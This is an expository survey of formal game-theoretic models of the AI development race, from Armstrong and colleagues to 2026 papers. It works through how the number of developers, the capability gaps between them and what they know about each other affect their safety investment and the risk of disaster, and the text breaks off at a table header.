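# How the closeness and number of competitors affect safety investment in formal models of the AI race

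## What a race model contains

A race model is a game in which developers compete to reach an AI system first and choose how much safety to give up for speed. In economics, a game consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. The players here are developers, which can be firms, laboratories, research teams or states. Researchers have used such models since at least 2013 to study whether competition makes advanced AI more dangerous, and whether the danger depends on how many competitors there are and how closely they follow one another.

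Each developer has a capability, which is how far its technology has advanced. The capability gap, written Δ, is the difference in capability between two developers, usually the leader and its nearest rival. A developer behind the leader is a laggard. Each developer also chooses a safety level, which is the share of its effort it puts into safety or the degree of precaution it takes. A higher safety level lowers the chance of disaster but slows the developer down. For example, a developer raises its safety level by holding back a finished system for three more months of testing, or by moving a tenth of its computing budget into safety research. A disaster is the bad outcome of unsafe development, and in most of these models it harms every developer, including those that took care.

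The prize is how much better off a developer is if it wins than if a rival wins. This is usually less than the whole value of the AI system, because a developer may still do quite well if a rival succeeds safely. Enmity, written e, measures how bad a developer considers a rival's safe success. At e = 0 the developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

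The model needs two more pieces before it can be solved. A contest success function is a formula that converts the developers' relative performance, or their arrival dates, into chances of winning. In the simplest one, each developer's chance equals its share of the total performance, so a developer that performs four times as well as its only rival has an 80% chance of winning. The decisiveness of the contest is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Modelers use it to predict what rivals will choose, though the rivals may all dislike the outcome.

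### Two developers and a table

In an illustrative example, two equally capable developers, A and B, can each be careful or fast. For each developer, winning safely is worth 100, seeing the rival win safely is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0, so the prize is 80 and the enmity is 0.8. A careful winner never causes a disaster, while a fast winner causes one a quarter of the time. A fast developer performs four times as well as a careful one, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance.

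| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 60, B 60 | A 32, B 64 |
| A is fast | A 64, B 32 | A 45, B 45 |

If both are careful, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, which averages 60. If only A is fast, it wins 80 percent of the time and three quarters of those wins are safe, so it expects 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 from winning plus 0.2 × 20 from losing, or 64. A therefore does better by being fast, whether B is careful (64 against 60) or fast (45 against 32). The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both are fast, each expects 45, and the chance of disaster is one in four. Both would prefer the outcome where both are careful, which gives each an expected 60 with no risk of disaster.

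Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe this pattern as a collective action problem among AI companies. A company that cuts safety improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. They also ask why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, do not all cut safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm they do, and that these pressures look weaker in AI.

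Safety acts like a public good here, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who contributed nothing to it. When A switches from careful to fast against a careful B, B loses 28 points. B's lower chance of taking the prize accounts for 24 of them, and the other 4 come from the disasters that A now sometimes causes, which also harm B. Those 4 points are a small example of a hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores. People outside the race also bear some of this danger, but the table leaves them out.

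### Where the table runs out

A table like this can show that a trap is possible, but it is of little use for judging whether closer or more numerous rivals make the trap worse. That depends on the contest success function, which is assumed in the example. Suppose that being fast gave a 60 percent chance of beating a careful rival instead of 80 percent. Cutting safety alone would then yield 53, less than the 60 from mutual care, and staying careful against a fast rival would yield 49, more than the 45 from matching it. Both developers would therefore be careful, even though the prize, enmity and disaster were unchanged.

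The effect of the number of developers is no simpler. If a third developer joins the original example and chances of winning still follow shares of performance, each developer expects about 47 points when all three are careful. A developer that is the only one to cut safety expects about 57. The gain from cutting is therefore about 10 points, up from 4 with two developers. It peaks at 11.5 points with five developers and falls to about 9 with ten, because each extra rival also reduces what a fast developer can expect to win.

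The size of the gap between competitors also affects safety. If A has a head start that makes it a four-to-one favourite when both are careful, A does better to stay careful as long as B does (84 against 72). But B gains by cutting safety (47.5 against 36), and once B cuts, A does better by cutting too (63 against 57.5). Both therefore cut safety, even though A would do better if both stayed careful. With a head start of sixteen to one, A stays careful whatever B does, and only B cuts.

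In the table, developers also choose only once, and the race has a finish line. Real developers watch each other and adjust, so their choices may depend on what they can see. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development could instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a small gap still gives every developer a reason to hurry, while a large one means the leader has no need to. They also acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, because late entrants can learn from the front-runner's research at little cost. Their argument requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage.

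### The patent-race ancestors

Economists built most of this machinery in the late 1970s and the 1980s, for firms racing to a patent. In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, *n* identical firms each pay a sum *x* at the start. The payment buys a rate of discovery *h(x)*, the chance per unit of time that the firm succeeds if nobody has yet, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. A firm's chance of eventually winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

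chance that firm *i* wins = *h(xᵢ)* / [*h(x₁)* + … + *h(xₙ)*]

This is the share rule from the example above, derived from random arrival dates. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, because the money is spent whether or not the firm wins, and each new rival makes a return less likely. The first discovery still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for each firm's reduced effort. For any given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society because it ignores how its own speed reduces the others' chances.

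A year later, Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) changed how the firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed entry cost and spends at a rate *x* until somebody wins. This reverses the effect of numbers on effort, so more rivals now make each firm try harder. A rival's success ends a firm's spending as well as its chance of winning, so a firm in a crowded race can afford to spend at a high rate because the race will not last long.

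The size of the reversal is easy to see in a worked case. Let the rate of discovery be the square root of spending, set the reward at 1, and ignore both discounting and the entry cost. The equilibrium spending of each firm is then:

| Number of firms | Paid once, at the start (Loury) | Paid per unit of time (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.184 |
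| 10 | 0.045 | 0.224 |

The two columns are in different units, a sum and a rate, so only the direction of change down each column is meaningful. The directions are opposite, entirely because firms pay up front in Loury's model and as they go in Lee and Wilde's. This makes the results hard to apply to AI, where developers pay in both ways. A data centre resembles an up-front payment, while salaries and electricity resemble a running cost.

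Both models leave out the gap between competitors. The firms have no position in the race, and their situation stays the same until one of them makes the discovery. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) modelled two players who may be at different distances from a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when the rival does make a difference, it is only in the first stage of the race. Gilbert (2006) explains the logic in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the economics of competition and innovation. If progress is certain and a leader can guarantee that it will stay in front, a laggard that understands this has no reason to keep spending, and once it drops out, the leader can proceed at its own pace. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1983 in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition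 in Patent Races*. In their model, a follower stays in only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

Laggards stay in the race when progress is uncertain. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models progress as partly a matter of luck, and finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap between them shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both competitors work harder if the follower catches up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) offers some laboratory support, since experimental subjects paired in simulated races made the highest average effort when they were tied.

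The claim that firms compete hardest when a race is close has respectable support, but it does not hold in every model. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past research continues to benefit a firm, so a leader can rely on what it already knows while the laggard spends more to catch up. In those simulations, firms may or may not compete hardest when they are level. Gilbert concludes that predictions about patent races depend on the precise nature of the discovery technology, and nobody has established what that is for AI.

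### What AI race models added

In a patent race, a firm that hurries spends more and may waste resources. AI race models add a disaster that speed makes more likely. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) identifies this as the difference between its model and older race models. In its model, research creates a danger common to all the firms, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both leader and follower.

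Once a model includes the possibility of disaster, the patent-race results do not carry over directly. Effort in a patent race rises as the gap between competitors shrinks, but this does not imply that safety falls in an AI race, because a developer that speeds up also endangers itself. A close rival makes speed more valuable, the risk of disaster makes it less attractive, and the model's assumptions determine which effect is larger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of the AI race, found that competition can reduce safety. The number of competitors also affects both individual behavior and the overall outcome. Loury's model separates how hard each firm tries from how soon the first one succeeds, and an AI model can likewise separate how careful each developer is from how likely a disaster is overall. If any developer can cause a disaster,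 adding developers may raise the overall risk even when each remains equally careful.

These questions matter in practice because of open-weight models, which are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that others can run and modify it. Anyone with enough computing power can then start from a published model instead of training one from scratch. This tends to put more developers in the race and to place them nearer the front, though how near has to be measured. The practical question is whether having many close followers lowers the leaders' safety level.

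Formal models disagree about how competition affects safety. In the oldest account, close rivalry reduces safety, and knowledge of each other's progress can reduce it further. In another group of models, adding developers shifts effort from safety to speed. In others, the effect depends on how decisive the contest is, so the same number of competitors does harm in one contest and little in another, or the danger comes from laggards, who cut safety because they are losing. By contrast, some models find that shared danger leads rivals to hold back, and others find that openness removes the prize that made racing worthwhile or leaves safety unchanged.

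## The case that close rivals and shared knowledge reduce safety

Armstrong and colleagues published their model in October 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, and in 2016 as a six-page article in the journal *AI & Society*. Several later race models extend it. The original model is short enough to work through in full, and doing so shows that some of its best-known conclusions hold only for certain settings.

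There are *n* developers. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A developer's score in the race is:

score = *c* − *s*

The competitor with the highest score wins, however narrow the margin. The winner then switches on its system, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

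A developer that abandons every precaution adds exactly 1 to its score, so the maximum capability μ determines how large differences in skill are relative to the most a developer can gain by cutting safety. If μ is 10, two developers differ in skill by about 3.3 on average, and cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, a small cut in safety can outweigh any difference in skill. When μ is close to 0, developers take almost no precautions in equilibrium.

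Each developer chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model three times, changing only what the developers know when they choose.

### When nobody knows any capability

In the first version, developers do not know any developer's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

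Since all the developers are in the same position, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them cuts its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of rivals. (With more rivals there are more to overtake, but each is less likely to be the only one in the way, and the two effects cancel exactly.) Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the cut gains the developer ε*es*/μ. Against this, the developer would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it now succeeds less often, which costs ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

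*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger than 1

More developers therefore mean less safety. The gain from a given cut in safety does not depend on *n*, but the expected harm to the developer shrinks as *n* grows, because a developer in a crowded field will probably lose and never have to run the system it made less safe.

### When each knows only its own

In the second version, each developer knows only its own capability, *x*, and the range its rivals' capabilities come from. The most capable developer wins in equilibrium, so a developer's chance of winning is the chance that all its rivals are weaker, (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

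The balance is the same as before, with one complication. Stronger developers spend part of their advantage on safety, which bunches the scores more tightly than the capabilities, so a small cut overtakes more rivals than it otherwise would. If *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, gain and cost are equal when *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′). The solution is a straight line:

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is larger than 1

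The more capable a developer is, the fewer risks it takes. With two developers and enmity of 1, a developer's safety level is half its capability, so it takes every precaution only if its capability is at least 2.

### When everyone knows everything

The claim that close rivals are dangerous comes from the third version, in which all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second developer by the capability gap Δ.

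The second developer has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Or it can undercut, which means choosing a safety level low enough to overtake. To make up the gap it has to go just below *s* − Δ, and since it then wins for certain, its expected payoff is also just below *s* − Δ. Undercutting does not pay if

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *es* ≤ Δ

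The leader wants to be as safe as it can without inviting this, so it chooses:

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is larger than 1

If enmity is 1, the gap is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second developer can win by dropping to just under 0.3. It would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.5, the second developer would have to abandon all precautions to overtake. That would make disaster certain, which is also worth nothing to it. The leader therefore settles at 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With enmity of 0.5 and the same gap, the leader can be completely safe.

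*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model that contains this one as a limiting case, and also derives the second developer's safety level. When Δ is smaller than *e*, that level is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. This makes the second developer's score exactly equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose the race if it took any extra precaution. At enmity of 1, the second developer takes no precautions.

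### The risk of disaster

The winner's safety level, *s*, is the chance that things go well, so the risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all the capabilities the winner might have, or over all possible gaps.

| What developers know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
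| All capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What developers know | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% |
| Own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| All capabilities | 41.7% | 67.2% |

For two developers with public capabilities, for instance, the sum is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12.

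The table shows both well-known results, with risk rising down each column as developers learn more and along each row as their number grows. Going from two developers to five adds at least 25 percentage points of risk in every row. Letting developers who already know their own capabilities see one another's adds 8 points with two developers and half a point with five. The number of developers therefore affects risk much more than shared knowledge does at these settings, though the order changes at others.

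### Only the nearest rival matters

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on Δ and *e*. The third developer faces the same choice as the second but has a larger gap to make up, so if undercutting the leader on safety does not benefit the second, it cannot benefit the third. Only a developer just behind the leader therefore affects the leader's safety level, no matter how many others are far behind.

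More developers raise the risk only because they are likely to bring the top two closer in capability. The expected gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), so with μ = 2 it is 0.67 for two developers, 0.33 for five and 0.18 for ten. The formula assumes that newcomers' capabilities are independent draws from the same range. A new developer that enters behind the existing second one changes neither the gap nor the risk, which is directly relevant to open-weight followers.

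Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging groups to merge, but the effect on safety depends on which groups merge. If the leader merges with the second developer, the gap to the next rival grows and the leader can invest more in safety. A merger between the sixth and seventh developers doesn't change the leader's safety investment unless the merged group overtakes the second developer.

### When more developers make the race safer

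Adding developers can lower the risk when information is private. The table below uses μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, so skill matters more and losing is less bad than in the earlier example.

| Number of developers | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 21.9% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 31.9% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 37.6% |

Armstrong and colleagues explain the fall in the middle column. When developers know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak one is less likely to win when there are more developers. They present this as a reversal that sets in when μ is high, but their formula also implies that it does not last. Each extra developer makes the others a little less careful at any given capability, because they are more likely to face a strong rival. With two developers, a capability of 1.5 is enough for a developer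 to choose complete safety. With five it takes 3, and with ten it takes 5.5, which is more than anyone can have when μ is 5. The risk is lowest at four developers and then rises. For any fixed μ and any enmity above 0, adding enough developers makes the race dangerous.

In this model, adding a competitor always reduces safety when capabilities are public. When nobody knows any developer's capability, including their own, adding one reduces safety once there are enough developers to create any risk. When developers keep their capabilities to themselves, adding one can raise or lower safety, depending on how many there already are.

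### Why knowledge usually raises the risk, and when it does not

In this model, the race is never more dangerous when developers know nothing than when they have some information. A developer that knows nothing cannot tell whether a cut in safety will decide the race. With μ = 2 and two developers, a cut of 0.1 changes the winner about one time in twenty, but it makes the system less safe every time the developer wins. Developers with information can take risks when doing so is more likely to help them win, such as when a weak developer learns that it needs to gamble or a leader learns that a rival is right behind it.

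The comparison between private and public knowledge is closer, but private knowledge is safer if μ is high. Under private knowledge, disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every developer to be weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/μⁿ. Under public knowledge, it is enough for the top two developers to be close together, and the probability of that falls only as 1/μ. With two developers and enmity of 1, doubling μ from 10 to 20 roughly halves the risk under public knowledge, from 9.7% to 4.9%, and cuts it to about a quarter under private knowledge, from 1.3% to 0.3%.

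When μ and enmity are both low, public knowledge is safer. With two developers, μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, the risk is 69.7% if each knows only its own capability and 18.7% if everything is public. The risk differs because complete safety is harder to reach with private knowledge. It requires a capability of at least *en* − *e* + 1, which is never below 1, so no developer can reach it if μ is below 1, however low the enmity. A leader with public knowledge needs only a gap of *e*. If enmity is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough, because the second developer would rather take the good consolation prize than gamble. The leader can rely on this only if it can see the gap. Under the model's formulas, public knowledge is also safer whenever μ is no larger than *e* and *e* is below 1.

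Armstrong and colleagues would therefore encourage developers to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust developers need to reach any agreement.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the first satellites. The United States had given its own programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, in full view of everyone. President Eisenhower then raised the priority of the delayed Vanguard project. An American test failed in December, and a satellite reached orbit in January 1958. The case is good evidence that a visible, close rival makes a laggard hurry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a failed satellite launch mostly harms whoever launched it, while a disaster in the model harms everybody.

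### How bad is losing, compared with a disaster?

The numbers for μ = 2 rest on the strong assumption that enmity is 1, the highest value the model allows.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain) or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a disaster does harm *C*, which can be larger than 1. They present this allowance for worse disasters as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues.

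These payoffs can be rescaled to match the older model's. Only the relative distances between payoffs affect a choice, so adding *C* to all three and dividing by 1 + *C* changes nobody's behavior. A safe win is then worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe loss 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*), as in the older model with enmity equal to *W*/(1 + *C*). Making a disaster worse therefore has the same effect as lowering enmity. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) but a disaster is nine times as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 9), enmity is 0.1.

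At that level, with μ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster in the older model falls from 41.7% to 4.9% for two developers and from 67.2% to 11.7% for five. Closer rivals and more rivals still reduce safety, but a developer that believes a disaster would kill everyone, including its own people, has little reason to gamble. The risk is high only if developers dread a rival's victory almost as much as such a disaster, or do not believe the danger is so great.

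Roussel and colleagues make the choice all or nothing and always give the laggard some chance of winning. Close rivalry is still the dangerous case. In one of their settings, racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, the winner takes everything and the two states are level. By their formulas, mutual racing is then the only equilibrium if *C* is below about 1.6 (enmity above 0.39). If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to be rational less often with more than two states, but they take this from Armstrong and colleagues and have not modelled it.

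### Lowering the stakes by sharing the prize

If enmity drives the risk, one way to lower it is to make losing less painful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the model to study one such proposal, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. Under the clause, AI firms promise in advance to give good causes a share of any extremely large profits they make from AI.

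Call the pledged share τ. Bova and colleagues also need a number *d* for how firms regard the donations: at *d* = 0 a donated dollar is as good as a dollar of one's own, and at *d* = 1 it is no better than a disaster. The clause makes winning worth a little less, since the winner gives some of the prize away, and losing worth more, since the losers also value the good causes. The firms then behave as if their enmity were:

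*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

In the earlier example, the leader had a gap of 0.5 and enmity of 1, and chose a safety level of 0.5. If firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity drops to 0.56 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.9. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 because it will very probably live to collect the prize, even though it gives half away. The second developer's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.36, so both would sign the pledge.

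Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from joining the clause when the race is more dangerous, including when the danger comes from the number of competitors. With two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, firms that do not yet know their capabilities would pledge the entire prize as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. With enough firms, they would accept even donations that they like less than a rival's victory. The exception is a leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe, which gains no safety from the clause and loses part of its prize.

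The result depends heavily on how sharply the leader's safety level responds to enmity in this model, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge for the case of public capabilities. It also requires a prize that the winner can divide, such as profits. A state racing for military superiority could not easily donate half of that superiority. The winner must also keep its promise just when the promise is hardest to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worried that a firm with such a large windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues reply that firms gain so much from the clause that they have a strong incentive to find ways to commit to it.

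### What the result rests on

Emery-Xu and colleagues single out as especially strong the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins. Under this assumption, a second developer can guarantee a win by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ, so a small gap forces the leader to cut its own safety sharply. If a narrow lead only makes winning more likely, the second developer gains less from cutting safety. This can change both the effect of closeness and whether public or private knowledge is safer.

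Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. They defend this almost as a matter of definition, since a less careful developer that gets a disastrous system running first has won. The assumption works if the race ends with the first system, but it works badly if the losers finish theirs a few months later, because the model leaves out the risk from those later systems. With public capabilities, the second developer is always less careful than the leader, and at an enmity of 1 it takes no precautions.

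Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case in which the loser's safety level affects the risk of disaster. They assume that two developers know nothing about capabilities, that the highest score still wins for certain, and that both developers contribute equally to overall safety. With μ = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.5, compared with 1 in the original model, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%. Each developer's precautions now partly protect its rival's success, which a developer with an enmity of 1 does not value.

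The developers also choose their safety levels only once, and simultaneously. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers might reach the same equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others until none gains by cutting further. This explanation doesn't cover a developer that starts carelessly and becomes more cautious as its system begins to look dangerous, or leads that grow or disappear during the race. Roussel and colleagues, whose model also has states choose only once, expect that in a longer race it would be rational to pause at first, then stop pausing once further safety work became worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

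Armstrong and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their 2016 article that their results point to ways of making AI development safer, if those results hold up "in more realistic models and analysis". The abstract of the 2013 report does not end with such a condition.

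## The case that more developers shift effort from safety to speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, an extra competitor matters only if it narrows the gap between the two leading developers. In two 2026 models that deal directly with the number of competitors, having more of them usually makes the race more dangerous, but developers shift resources from safety to speed only in the first model.

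### Splitting a fixed pool

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the model as a version of Armstrong and colleagues' game with market structure added. As in the older game, each firm chooses this split only once.

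The main result is that fragmentation, which means dividing the same total resources among more firms, raises both the industry's total speed and the risk that AGI turns out disastrously once somebody builds it. Because total resources don't change, the extra speed comes entirely from resources taken away from safety.

The National Bureau of Economic Research generally limits the full paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues to subscribers, and the public abstract and their university's account give the results without equations. A small model with similar ingredients, but not their formulas, illustrates how such results can arise.

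Suppose each developer puts a share *y* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of finishing in any short period is proportional to the resources it puts into speed. If it finishes first, the chance of disaster is *y*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to everyone else, and a disaster is worth −0.5 to every developer. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones.

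A developer that finishes first can therefore expect (1 − *y*) − 0.5*y*, which is 1 − 1.5*y*. Let *U* be what the race is worth to it before anyone has finished. Moving a little more into speed makes it likelier to finish now, which brings 1 − 1.5*y*. The move also makes each of its possible wins riskier, which costs another 1.5*y*, and finishing ends the race, so the developer gives up *U*. In equilibrium the gain equals the costs:

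1 − 3*y* = *U*, which is the same as *y* = (1 − *U*)/3

A developer puts more into speed when it expects less from the race (a lower *U*). Splitting the pool lowers *U* because each developer has a smaller chance of the prize but still suffers the full harm of any disaster. The table assumes that AGI would arrive at a rate of 50% a year if the whole pool went into speed, and that developers discount the future at 5% a year.

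| Developers sharing the pool | Value of the race to each (*U*) | Risk of disaster | Risk if each has five times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 17.7% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 31.6% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | −0.03 | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| 10 | −0.09 | 36.4% | 37.2% |

The risk equals the share of the pool that goes into speed, so the third column shows both. Most of the added risk comes from the first few splits. Going from one developer to two adds 10 points, while going from five to ten adds 2.

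### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size, four firms in their illustration, above which firms race even though their expected payoff from AGI is negative. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive.

In an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains why a firm would stay in such a race. A firm that leaves still suffers if one of the others causes a disaster, so it may as well stay and hope to win. In the illustration with five developers, each expects −0.03 from racing. One that dropped out while the other four continued would expect −0.13, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face most of the danger. All five would prefer that nobody raced, which is worth 0.

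Bueno de Mesquita applies this to AI executives who ask for regulation while spending billions on development. In the model, a firm can sincerely want industry-wide rules out of self-interest rather than public spirit, because rules that bind its rivals relieve it of the pressure to keep pace with them.

In the paper, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster changes sign at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer. The last column of the illustration has the same pattern, which the formula for *y* explains. More resources bring the end of the race closer, so developers discount it less. If the race has a positive value to them, *U* becomes larger and they put less into speed, whereas if it has a negative value, *U* becomes more negative and they put in more.

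A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry of two or three firms. Dziuda suggests combining policies that keep the number of competitors low with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability. Dziuda also sees merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety first, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to be more careful. But in the illustration, the number of developers matters much more than their resources, except for a monopolist. Giving two developers five times the resources lowers the risk by 2 points, while merging them lowers it by 10.

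A field above the critical size isn't necessarily very dangerous. In the illustration, the critical size is 2 + 1/*D*, where *D* is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win. If *D* is 9 instead of 0.5, the critical size falls from four to just over two, so three developers race at a negative expected value. They are also much more careful, and the risk of disaster is 5% instead of 32%. Low enmity has the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

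### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that more developers make the race faster, but its developers cannot cut their safety effort. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a developer that speeds up takes computing power from its customers. The danger still rises because powerful systems arrive after safety research has had less time.

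The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month of this period carries some chance of disaster, called the hazard. The hazard rises with capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The monthly hazards sum to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

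The central quantity is the value of a month, *V*, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, *H*. If *V* is 1%, a month's delay lowers *H* by 0.01. Delay doesn't always help, because it also means more months with a dangerous system. If safety research achieved nothing, *V* would be negative in Gan's calibration, and developers would have no reason to slow down, even by agreement.

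Suppose *N* equally placed developers are racing and one considers delaying its arrival by a month. In Gan's baseline, each developer produces one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by only *V*/*N*. The delay also has two drawbacks for the developer. The first is ordinary discounting at a monthly rate *r*, because the payoff comes later.

The second cost is a lower chance of winning the prize. Gan makes this chance depend on differences in arrival dates, so that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by *e*^κ. When all developers are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces it by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². The prize is worth Π, and every developer also keeps an enterprise value *B* if there is no disaster, so each developer's stake is Π/*N* + *B*. A month's delay reduces that stake by a fraction κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,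 where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the developers' combined stake.

In equilibrium the benefit of another month equals its cost:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition for racing:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by at least the right-hand side. If the developers chose a single speed together, this threshold would be just *r*, because they would count the whole hazard and somebody would win the prize whatever speed they chose. Choosing separately raises the threshold by (*N* − 1)*r* because of the hazard externality and by κ(*N* − 1)π because of the contest for the prize.

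### Two, three and four developers

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month and the prize at three times the enterprise value. At that κ, a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55%. The prize's share π is 0.6 with two developers, 0.5 with three and about 0.43 with four, so the hurdles are:

- two developers: 0.50 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0% a month
- three developers: 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.3% a month
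- four developers: 1.00 + 7.5 × 3 × 0.43 = 10.6% a month

Each extra developer raises both parts. Every developer counts a smaller fraction of the danger it creates and has one more rival from which it can win the prize. The prize's share of the total falls, but not by enough to offset the extra rival.

| Who chooses the speed | Computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
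|---|---|---|---|
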